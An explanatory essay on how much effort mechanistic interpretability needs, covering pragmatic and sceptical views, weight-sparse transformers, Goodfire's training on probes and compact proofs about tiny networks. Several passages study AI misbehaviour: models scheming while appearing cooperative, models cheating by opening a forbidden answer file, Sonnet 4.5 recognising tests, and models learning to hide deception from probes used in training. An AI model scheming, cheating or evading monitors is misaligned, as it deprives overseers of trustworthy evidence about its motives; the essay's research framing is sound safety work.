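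Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this approach, but only for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. They should then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found, and if they find none, they may extend the period once. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason with its base model. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but failed to do so at the right times. They tested this by having the base model write the text while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, although nobody had traced how either model reasons.

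Nanda's team would study a network in finer detail when standard methods fail on a task that matters. Researchers would then find out why the methods fail, improve them and compare the new version with the old ones. Even a very complicated method is acceptable if it performs better in this comparison. The team holds ambitious reverse-engineering to the same standard and describes it as one bet among several.

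### Why the pragmatists expect returns to fall

In a footnote, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Researchers have succeeded mostly with the structure and made little progress on the tail. If this is right, later effort explains much less than early effort. The team says its change of direction doesn't depend on this picture.

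It also lists practical obstacles. Ablation can hide what a part does, because other parts may compensate when it is removed. Models now produce long answers by random sampling and use software tools, so there is much more to trace. Autoencoders still leave sizeable reconstruction errors. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones missed, which suggests that the errors contain real information as well as noise.

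Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview he recorded with Nanda in July 2025, describes the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. If this gives each concept an 81% chance of detection, a monitor that has to detect three independent concepts together would succeed about 53% of the time. Wiblin adds that other techniques would have to fill the gaps.

The main objection to the pragmatic approach is that it may stop research before the returns arrive. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but compete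 with methods that don't require it. The work that survives may therefore be whatever outperformed those methods, even if it taught people little.

Lindsey's approach gives this objection some support. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of letting them guide the research. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it can explore with less risk of wasting time.

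A two-week limit is a particular problem if each finding about a network makes the next one faster to reach. Suppose the first finding takes ten weeks and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first 16 findings would take about 81 weeks, and the 17th would be the first to take less than two. The team's rule requires promising signs, not complete findings, so it wouldn't necessarily end such a project. But the researchers would need to show early on that their effort per finding was falling.

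### Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare capable networks to other complex systems with huge numbers of weak, interacting connections, such as the weather, which scientists usually study through large-scale patterns. In their view, a network needs much of its complexity to handle situations that no simple rule covers. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

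The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in mind, which Hendrycks and Hiscott put at about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They doubt that anyone can describe the model's behaviour so briefly. If someone could, they argue, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller and more efficient.

A short explanation can describe a model's core features, but it will leave out the many unusual cases in which the right answer isn't obvious. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that these cases are often where the risks are. If a paragraph correctly predicted a medical model's advice 99.9% of the time, but the other 0.1% of cases involved dangerous combinations of drugs, it would be of little help in deciding whether the model is safe.

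They also point to a poor track record:

- Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text.
- Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (mostly weights). The parts they identified worked less well after a slight change in the format of the questions.
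- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a network, barely changed in some tests when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.

These examples don't all count equally against mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues classify saliency maps separately, because the maps relate outputs to inputs without describing the computation in between. Because AI agents can now do much of this work, the months spent on Chinchilla are also weaker evidence of how long it takes. The failure after a small change in format is more serious, since an explanation that agents produce quickly could fail in the same way.

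Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce spending on mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail, though they don't want all of it to stop. They prefer representation engineering, a method of looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthening or weakening them. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the change of direction at Google DeepMind entirely foreseeable.

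### Whether a large network must have a long explanation

Something very large can still be easy to describe. A table of the products of every pair of whole numbers below a million would have about a trillion entries and fill several terabytes, but anyone who knows long multiplication can reproduce it from a paragraph of instructions. If a network had learned such a method, the explanation would be much shorter than its file size suggests.

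Real language models also vary in how well they perform for their size. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) compares its own models with others on the same collection of text. Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters, had a loss of 1.720, almost as good as the 1.704 of a Cerebras model with 6.7 billion. Pythia was trained on more text, but the two used similar amounts of computing. So the larger model has more parameters than its performance requires. But this is a reduction of a little over half, while going from a terabyte to a kilobyte is a billionfold reduction. The comparison refutes the claim that a large model must be incompressible, but not the weaker claim that nobody can fit a capable one into a paragraph.

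Defenders can also reject the standard that an explanation should fit in a paragraph. Olah doesn't expect explanations to be that short. An explanation also doesn't need to contain everything the network knows. Someone can explain how a phone book is organized without listing the numbers, then look one up when needed. Similarly, researchers might explain how a model stores and retrieves facts without listing them all. This works for exceptions only if the explanation includes which inputs trigger them, and finding that out could still take a lot of work.

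A more fundamental disagreement is over whether networks contain anything people can understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that researchers only assume AI reasoning follows steps a person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. Long multiplication shows that this is possible in principle, but researchers can only learn how much of networks' behaviour works this way by studying real ones.

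The argument's last step, that the risk lies in the exceptions, is often but not always right. For example, Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize tests was widespread enough to change the result of a whole set of tests, and a single direction was enough to reduce it. Representation engineering also summarizes a model very briefly, so it should lose exceptions too. Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that they judge it by whether the model behaves safely and don't need a complete explanation. But then they should also judge mechanistic methods by results, as Nanda's team proposes.

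### What the last few percent can hide

The pragmatists and the sceptics agree that current explanations leave something out. In the online debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues mainly discussed how much this matters. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued that explanations can recover most of a model's performance while missing everything that makes the model capable.

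They argue that a badly damaged network is too low a baseline. Even a small, old model such as GPT-2 small closes most of the performance gap between such a network and GPT-4, because much of predicting text is knowing common words and basic grammar. An explanation that recovers most of a network's performance may therefore cover only what weak models can already do.

The losses that Dey and colleagues published show how this happens. Their models choose among 50,257 possible tokens. Guessing uniformly gives a loss equal to the natural logarithm of that number, about 10.82. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, has a loss of 1.572, so the gap is about 9.25. An explanation that recovers 95% of the gap leaves 5% of it, or 0.46, and so has a loss of

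$$1.572 + 0.05 \times 9.25 \approx 2.03$$

The table compares this with the smaller models in the same family.

| What predicts the text | Loss | Share of the gap recovered | Training computing, relative to the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 13 billion parameters | 1.572 | 100% | 100% |
| Model with 6.7 billion parameters | 1.704 | 98.6% | 27% |
| Model with 2.7 billion parameters | 1.834 | 97.2% | 5% |
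| Explanation that recovers 95% | 2.03 | 95% | Under 1% |

The last figure comes from the formula that Dey and colleagues fitted to relate compute to loss. The explanation predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a hundredth of the compute. By the same formula, matching a model trained with half the compute would require recovering about 99.4% of the gap. Small differences in loss also accompany large differences in ability. Across seven tests of common-sense reasoning, the largest model averaged 57.0% accuracy and the 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.2%, even though the smaller model recovers 97.2% of the gap.

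A better baseline makes the percentage more informative. Suppose the baseline were instead a simple predictor with a loss of 7, such as one based on token frequencies. Recovering 95% of the gap between this predictor and the target model would give a loss of about 1.84, close to that of the model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is still much weaker than the target model.

OpenAI found the same problem in GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations at one layer with a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. This recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero, but the modified model performed only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues consider the second figure the more natural measure. Even that figure counts the contribution of features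 that nobody has explained, and replacing each feature with a person's description of it would probably lower performance further.

### Whether the missing performance matters

Greenblatt concluded that ambitious interpretability would need to explain about 99% of a large model's performance. By his rough calculation, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance is no better than GPT-3.5, even with a baseline that accounts for word frequency. The explanations available in 2023 fell far short. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that reduces the chance of repeating an earlier word. His students' explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%.

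Nanda called the argument compelling but did not accept the 99% standard. He thought the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, not from being slightly better everywhere. An explanation could cover those places and still lose a lot of average performance elsewhere. Nanda also suspected that some of the loss comes from the test itself, because ablation puts the rest of the network in states that never occurred in training. Greenblatt and Shlegeris saw no reason to attribute the loss to the test when the explanation might be wrong.

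Average loss can't settle this, because two sets of predictions with the same average can fail on very different inputs. The debaters proposed testing explanations on tasks where strong models do much better than weak ones. On a set of programming problems, for example, Greenblatt put GPT-4's score at 50% and GPT-3.5's at 20%. An explanation that could reach 40% by itself would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacks. He expected reaching that 40% to be about as hard as reaching 98% on ordinary text, because programming uses so much of the model.

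In the comments, John Wentworth agreed that 99% is a reasonable everyday standard, but thought researchers could make useful progress without explaining a whole mechanism. They could look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of the network's behaviour, and ignore everything else. Rohin Shah replied that interpretability researchers already try to do this, and that they reach 99% only by including a large share of the network. He thought networks really are this messy, so better methods wouldn't remove the problem. Wentworth thought the methods were still primitive. Shah was still optimistic about interpretability, because he wasn't convinced that practical uses require 99%.

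How much explanation is enough depends on what it is for. To show that a model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing cooperative, researchers have to worry about everything they haven't explained. Greenblatt thought that even an explanation of every part might miss dangerous interactions between the parts. Finding evidence that a model is scheming could be much easier, because one convincing example would be enough.

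Sam Marks suggested another use for partial understanding. Suppose a model has one feature for true statements and another for statements people believe, and the two agree on every example researchers can label. A classifier trained on those examples might learn either. If researchers could see that one feature depends on the model's reasoning about people, they could choose the other without understanding the rest of the network. Greenblatt thought this reasonable but worried that researchers would find thousands of features that look somewhat like truth, with no clear way to choose among them.

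### What each version predicts

If the pragmatists are right, results on practical tasks should improve quickly with simple methods and then level off as researchers add detail. Detailed methods should occasionally do better, mainly on tasks where simple ones have already failed. Results that kept improving with more detail, or appeared only once an explanation was nearly complete, would count against this view. If detailed explanations became much easier to produce, that would change where it makes sense to stop, but it wouldn't show that stopping was a mistake when they were harder to produce.

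Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument implies that explanations short enough to use will keep failing on unusual inputs, even as their average accuracy improves. On a cost curve, these failures would appear as a floor. Hendrycks and Hiscott should also expect methods that work with large-scale patterns to be better at preventing rare failures. Their view would be seriously weakened if researchers used a detailed but manageable explanation to predict rare failures that ordinary testing and representation engineering had both missed. The pragmatists could easily accept such a result. Disappointing results from sparse autoencoders fit both views, so they don't help much in choosing between them.

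Greenblatt and Nanda's disagreement is easier to test. Researchers can replace part of a strong model with an explanation that recovers 95% of its performance, then give the altered model problems that only strong models solve. By Greenblatt's argument, the altered model should usually fail. If it solves most of the problems, the missing 5% matters less than the comparison with weaker models implies.

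## The view that the cost should be paid when the network is trained

Cammarata, Nanda and Hendrycks disagree about how closely to study a network, but most of the networks they argue about were trained without regard to legibility. Other researchers would change the training to make networks easier to understand. This saves work for whoever has to explain the network, but its developer has to pay for more computing or accept a less capable model.

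One argument for this approach is that sparse autoencoders add errors. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that a circuit built from an autoencoder's features may reflect the autoencoder's abstractions as well as the network's own mechanisms. If researchers can understand the neurons and weights directly, they don't need the autoencoder.

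### Holding most weights at zero

Gao's team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers. A neuron in an ordinary, or dense, network connects to every number in this list, but a neuron in a sparse network connects to only a few, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

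Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The network starts out dense, and the share of weights allowed to be nonzero falls gradually over the first half of training. Allowing only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero also helped somewhat.

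To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they ran a second optimization to search for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. This optimization gave an on–off switch to every node, meaning a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the running state. The search stopped at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

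The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Gao and colleagues measure size mainly by counting edges, the nonzero weights between nodes. This measure favours sparse models, because a dense model usually has more edges between the same number of nodes.

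### A circuit for closing quotation marks

The smallest circuit they describe in full has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and likewise for single quotes. The model does this in four steps:

1. The opening quote sets channels of the running state that differ between the two kinds of quote.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
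3. When the string is about to end, an attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies most from the positions that match best. The query is constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the best match is the opening quote.
4. The head copies the output of the type neuron. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value a single one.

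If the match score is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 50 other tokens, the head gives the quote e⁵/(e⁵ + 50), or about 75%, of its attention. This is more than enough to carry over a plus or minus sign.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its two neurons and attention channels have to the rest of the network. The researchers think someone could have found it without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether to close one list or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

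The averaging should make a long nested list look like a flat one, because two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole model, which did close long nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

### The price in computing and ability

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On an H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose units manage about 60 trillion, so skipping the zeros could in theory be faster once fewer than about one weight in 16 is nonzero. In practice, the researchers found that it was faster only when fewer than one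 in 100 was nonzero. Their training method couldn't use the faster code because it still calculates updates for all the weights.

Researchers have to explain a model only once, but running it costs money every time it is used. If a dense model cost $1 million a year to run, a sparse equivalent would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones or to reach the frontier. In a comment in *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Gao calls the need for special training a downside that his team accepts because the training makes the circuits so clean.

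The loss of ability is easier to reduce. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size shrinks its circuits but makes its predictions worse. Making the network wider with the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, since there are more places to put each connection and fewer connections per neuron. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's researchers take this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. But they struggled to keep models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge a year later. By comparison, Qwen3-32B, one of the models in Cammarata's audits, has about 32 billion weights.

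Limiting the number of active neurons may be cheaper than limiting connections. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 versions of a five-layer model on children's stories, varying the width of the neuron layers and how many neurons could be active at once. The loss L roughly followed

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where M is the width relative to the running state and K is the number of active neurons per layer. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels this out.

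The main sparse model uses 8 of its 8,192 neurons in each layer for each token. A language model given only a description of one of these neurons was right 87% of the time about whether a passage activated it. For neurons in a dense model with the same loss, it was right 61% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. But the dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons. The sparse model also has to calculate every neuron's activation before it can pick the top eight, so the extra width still adds computation.

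### Reading single weights

Sparse models also make it easier to study what a single weight does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A good rule recovers most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second.

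They scored the best rule for each weight on ten new samples of text. In Gao's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that worked reliably, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had such a rule. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different weights handle numbers with one, two or three digits, which a label for the whole neuron would not show.

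Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation if weights of zero count as explained. At 99% sparsity, however, the zeros account for 99 percentage points of that coverage and the interpreted weights for only 0.15. About 85% of the connections that do something still lack a reliable rule. Some may need more complicated rules than the method allows, because it considers only nearby tokens. Even a correct rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

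### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

Jacob Drori repeated much of the OpenAI study on ordinary English, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of his three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third, so the original result doesn't depend only on the choice of measure. But in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), he also found that pruning can produce a neat circuit that the original model doesn't use.

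In one test he used the pruning method to look for a circuit that completes a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This task is nonsense, and there was no reason for the model to learn it, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". A model can find the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule works only when the two names differ in gender. Drori pruned the model on sentences where the names always differed in gender, then tested the resulting circuits on sentences where both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun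 an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero because they had kept only the second rule.

Drori blames the pruning method but doesn't reject sparse training. He also set inactive nodes to zero, while Gao's team set them to their averages, and he suspects that using averages would have made his circuits of around 100 nodes more faithful. A commenter suggested removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on a convenient combination of removals. If faithful circuits are several times larger, the 16-fold saving could shrink, depending on how much the dense model's circuits also grow.

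### From a legible small model to an ordinary large one

If sparse models take too much compute to deploy, their value depends partly on what researchers can learn from them about dense models. Gao and colleagues hope that both kinds learn the same circuit patterns, so that researchers could study an interpretable model as capable as GPT-3 to learn what to look for in a larger model. The mistake that both kinds make on long lists is weak evidence for this. Sparse and dense models also have trouble predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points.

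The team also tried to link a sparse model directly to an existing dense one. It trained the sparse model with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention or neuron layer. Training penalized poor translations. It also used hybrids, in which one model started a calculation and the other finished it, and rewarded them for matching the dense model's output.

The researchers then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote. They set the sparse model's channel for quote type to its single-quote value and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect. This shows that a legible model can help people find useful directions in a dense one, at least in two easy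 cases, but not that the dense model follows the same steps. For large models, the team suggests building a bridged model only for a narrow topic such as deception, which would reduce the computation needed.

Korznikov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, compressing a layer of their sparse model into a dense one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The sparse model can also be used to test interpretability tools, because its real units are known. A sparse autoencoder with the correct number of features recovered directions with an average similarity of 0.47 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer's calculation instead of just its output, scored 0.71. Both tools might do worse on a dense model, where their results can't be checked this way.

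### Intentional design

Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, wants to keep using ordinary networks but control what they learn. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, calls this intentional design in his February 2026 essay for the company, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath would use interpretability tools to see what the model would learn from each example, and then choose which lessons to keep.

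McGrath's example is a text that solves maths problems in pirate-speak. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the update from one text into sparse autoencoder features by measuring how far the update pushes along each feature's direction, weighted by how active the feature is. Some of these features concern maths and others concern pirates. Simply deleting the pirate part of the update fails, because pirate-speak still helps the model fit the data, so the model learns another way to represent it. His principle is "not fighting backprop", which means leaving the model an easier way to satisfy the training objective than working around the intervention.

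This needs much less detail than a full circuit. McGrath thinks current tools can already shape broad traits such as caution or wordiness, and that success in training gives researchers a practical measure of whether their tools are improving.

Goodfire's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to spot false claims and to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them. The grades served as rewards in further training, which cost about $2,500. If a language model that checked facts on the web had been used instead of the probes, the same budget would have covered only 3 to 5 of the roughly 360 training steps.

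The complete system made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model initially writing fewer false claims. Another 35 came from corrections in the text preventing later errors, and about 12.5 from the corrections themselves. So most of the benefit depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model, which adds computation, though far less than weight sparsity does.

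Goodfire has since extended the idea in two ways. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) forecasts which behaviours a set of preference data will strengthen, so that developers can fix the data before training. Ai2, which makes the open Olmo models, says Goodfire tested whether the method could trace a known fault in them to its source. In November, Goodfire reported using probes to discourage cheating. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes models that could open a file of answers to maths puzzles but were told not to. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces cheating, but it has tried this only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest.

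### Whether networks learn to evade the tools

Critics call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Satya Benson (2026) describes the worry that pressure to satisfy an interpretability tool eventually makes the tool less reliable. If a probe penalizes deceptive thoughts, the model might stop deceiving people, or it might represent deception in a way the probe can't detect, and the probe's score would improve by the same amount in either case.

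In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) thinks the strongest concern about such training is losing an independent test of a model's motives. Developers already train on a model's behaviour, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good motives. The model's internals could provide better evidence, but only if training hasn't shaped them to look good.

Goodfire replies that the danger depends on the method. In the work on false claims, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing its text, not by rearranging its activations. The probes still worked on its activations after training, which Goodfire takes as evidence that changing the behaviour was easier than hiding it. The reward is less well protected than the activations, because a model could still learn to word false claims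 so that the probes on the frozen copy miss them.

McGrath also proposes using different tools for training and testing. The training tools have to use little compute, while the tests can be slow and thorough because developers run them only once before release. Suppose a training tool detects 90 of 100 possible faults, and training removes them. An independent tool with the same detection rate would catch nine of the remaining ten, but a tool that misses the same faults would catch none. McGrath acknowledges that this limits the approach, because many of the best tools share assumptions about how networks represent things.

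One of Benson's commenters was unconvinced by the idea of choosing among the parts of an update, arguing that unless researchers understand every part, the pressure moves to those they don't understand. Nanda thinks the research is worthwhile because nobody yet knows how easily training breaks these tools. He worries more about probes that researchers periodically retrain during training than about frozen ones, because the model could become hard for any probe to read. If a frozen probe fails, researchers may still be able to train a new one afterwards.

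Other experiments show that an accurate reading of a model can make a poor reward even without evasion. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), found a probe that could almost perfectly identify a small model's correct arithmetic solutions, but performance collapsed when the probe was added to the reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports that choosing a robot's actions by their sparse autoencoder features raised the internal score without making the robot more successful. The features were correlated with success but didn't produce it, and the robot can't have learned to evade the measure because nothing was trained in that test.

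In a discussion of Goodfire's plans on themanxloiner's shortform, McGrath said he would endorse these methods for training a frontier model only if someone found a strong solution to the problem of independent testing. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that developers would wait for one. The commenter expected them to use a method if it seemed to stop cheating and nobody had shown that it hid the cheating instead.

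## How cost rises as an explanation approaches exactness in very small networks

Even when a network is trained to be legible, it is unclear how much work the last few percent of an explanation take. This is hard to measure in large models because nobody has a complete explanation of one to compare with. Researchers can run a very small network on every possible input, so they can find its true accuracy and measure how far explanations of different lengths fall short of it.

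Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average these were right 99.92% of the time.

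### How the network finds the largest number

The attention head concentrates on the largest number and copies it to the output. It gives each number a score that rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. If the input is 40, 39, 10 and 5, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention and the 39 gets nearly all the rest.

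Some details don't fit this sentence. The network also has components that respond to a number's position in the list, although accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed the one that affects attention. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

Gross and colleagues then turned this understanding into proofs. Each proof is a calculation on the network's weights that produces a guaranteed minimum accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the calculation is valid for any network of this design. They wrote 102 proof strategies, ran them on all 151 copies and counted the arithmetic operations each strategy needed.

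The longest proof runs the network on every input and requires no understanding of the network. A much shorter one treats the network's parts separately. To cover the input 50, 10, 30, 20, it checks simpler lists such as 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. A property of attention guarantees that if the network is right on all the simpler lists, it is right on the original. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, instead of the fourth power.

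The shortest proofs use the whole explanation to avoid even these cases. For example, they group all numbers well below the largest and assume those numbers have the worst possible effect on the output.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler lists | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
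| Same, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Use the whole explanation, without an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The "direct path" in the table is the route by which the last number in the list affects the output without passing through the attention head.

### What the extra operations buy

Lengthening the proof from 2²¹ to 2²⁵ operations, a 16-fold increase, shrinks the gap between the guaranteed and the true accuracy from 29.7 percentage points to 4.6. Over this range, each halving of the gap makes the proof about 2.8 times as long. Closing the last 4.6 points multiplies its length by another four million.

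At the earlier rate, shrinking the gap from 4.6 points to 0.1 would have made the proof only about 300 times longer. None of the 102 strategies falls between the two longest proofs, so the jump may be partly because nobody has found a proof in that range. A better idea can also help a great deal. Adding the averaging trick to the proof that uses the whole explanation doubles the guaranteed accuracy, from 34.9% to 70.2%, without making the proof much longer.

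To illustrate the trick, suppose an output is the sum of two parts that depend on the same input number. The first part is 10 when that number is even and 0 when it is odd, and the second is 0 when it is even and 10 when it is odd. The sum is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately adds 0 and 0, so it guarantees only that the sum is at least 0. If the proof first moves the second part's average for even numbers and its average for odd numbers into the first part, the first part is always 10 and the second is always 0, so the proof guarantees 10. The researchers can tell where to make this move because they know which parts of the network vary with which inputs.

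In these results, understanding the network makes a proof shorter, and mistakes in that understanding loosen its guarantee. Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the explanation. Running every input leaves about 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 possible outputs on each input. The proof from simpler lists leaves 2¹⁴, and the shortest proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³.

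The looser guarantees come from treating small effects as if they followed the explanation exactly. Several short proofs assume that attention scores depend only on the size of each number. This assumption was more accurate in some of the 151 copies than in others, and those copies got higher guarantees from proofs of the same length. The guarantee can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is. This measure is harder to fool than matching outputs on a test set, because anything the explanation leaves out lowers the guarantee by as much as it possibly could.

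The researchers also tried the technique on 604 more networks with lists of other lengths, but these were still attention-only networks doing a toy task. They couldn't shorten the explanation of one part of the original network. Although they understood that this part copied numbers, they couldn't bound its errors without multiplying out its weights in full.

### Why small errors grow

Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of unexplained errors as a main obstacle to larger proofs. The matrix that sets the attention scores is the product of several smaller ones, and a single pattern describes it very well, since its strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next. Approximating each smaller matrix by its own main pattern, without multiplying them out, would take less computation. But a proof then has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, and the resulting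 limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Random errors usually cancel to a large extent. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum of 100. A tighter bound requires an argument that the errors can't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short argument exists, because the errors have no structure to describe. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that assume errors behave typically.

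The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has taken this route with mechanistic estimates. Its researchers want to know how often a model would do something catastrophic, even when that is too rare to show up in tests. A million sampled runs would miss a one-in-a-billion failure 99.9% of the time. Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that an estimate is mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. This rule applies to the network's components as well as to the whole. Winer says the centre still has no precise definition of the term.

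### Two tests for an estimate

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for attempts to understand networks fully. *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a network's performance as a mechanistic estimate of that performance, and describes two ways to judge the estimate.

One is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence remains. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048, or 2¹¹, adds 11 bits. The total includes every surprising fact the explanation relies on, plus any surprise left in the network's actual accuracy given the explanation. The centre considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it, because a full explanation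 shouldn't need more coincidence than training can account for.

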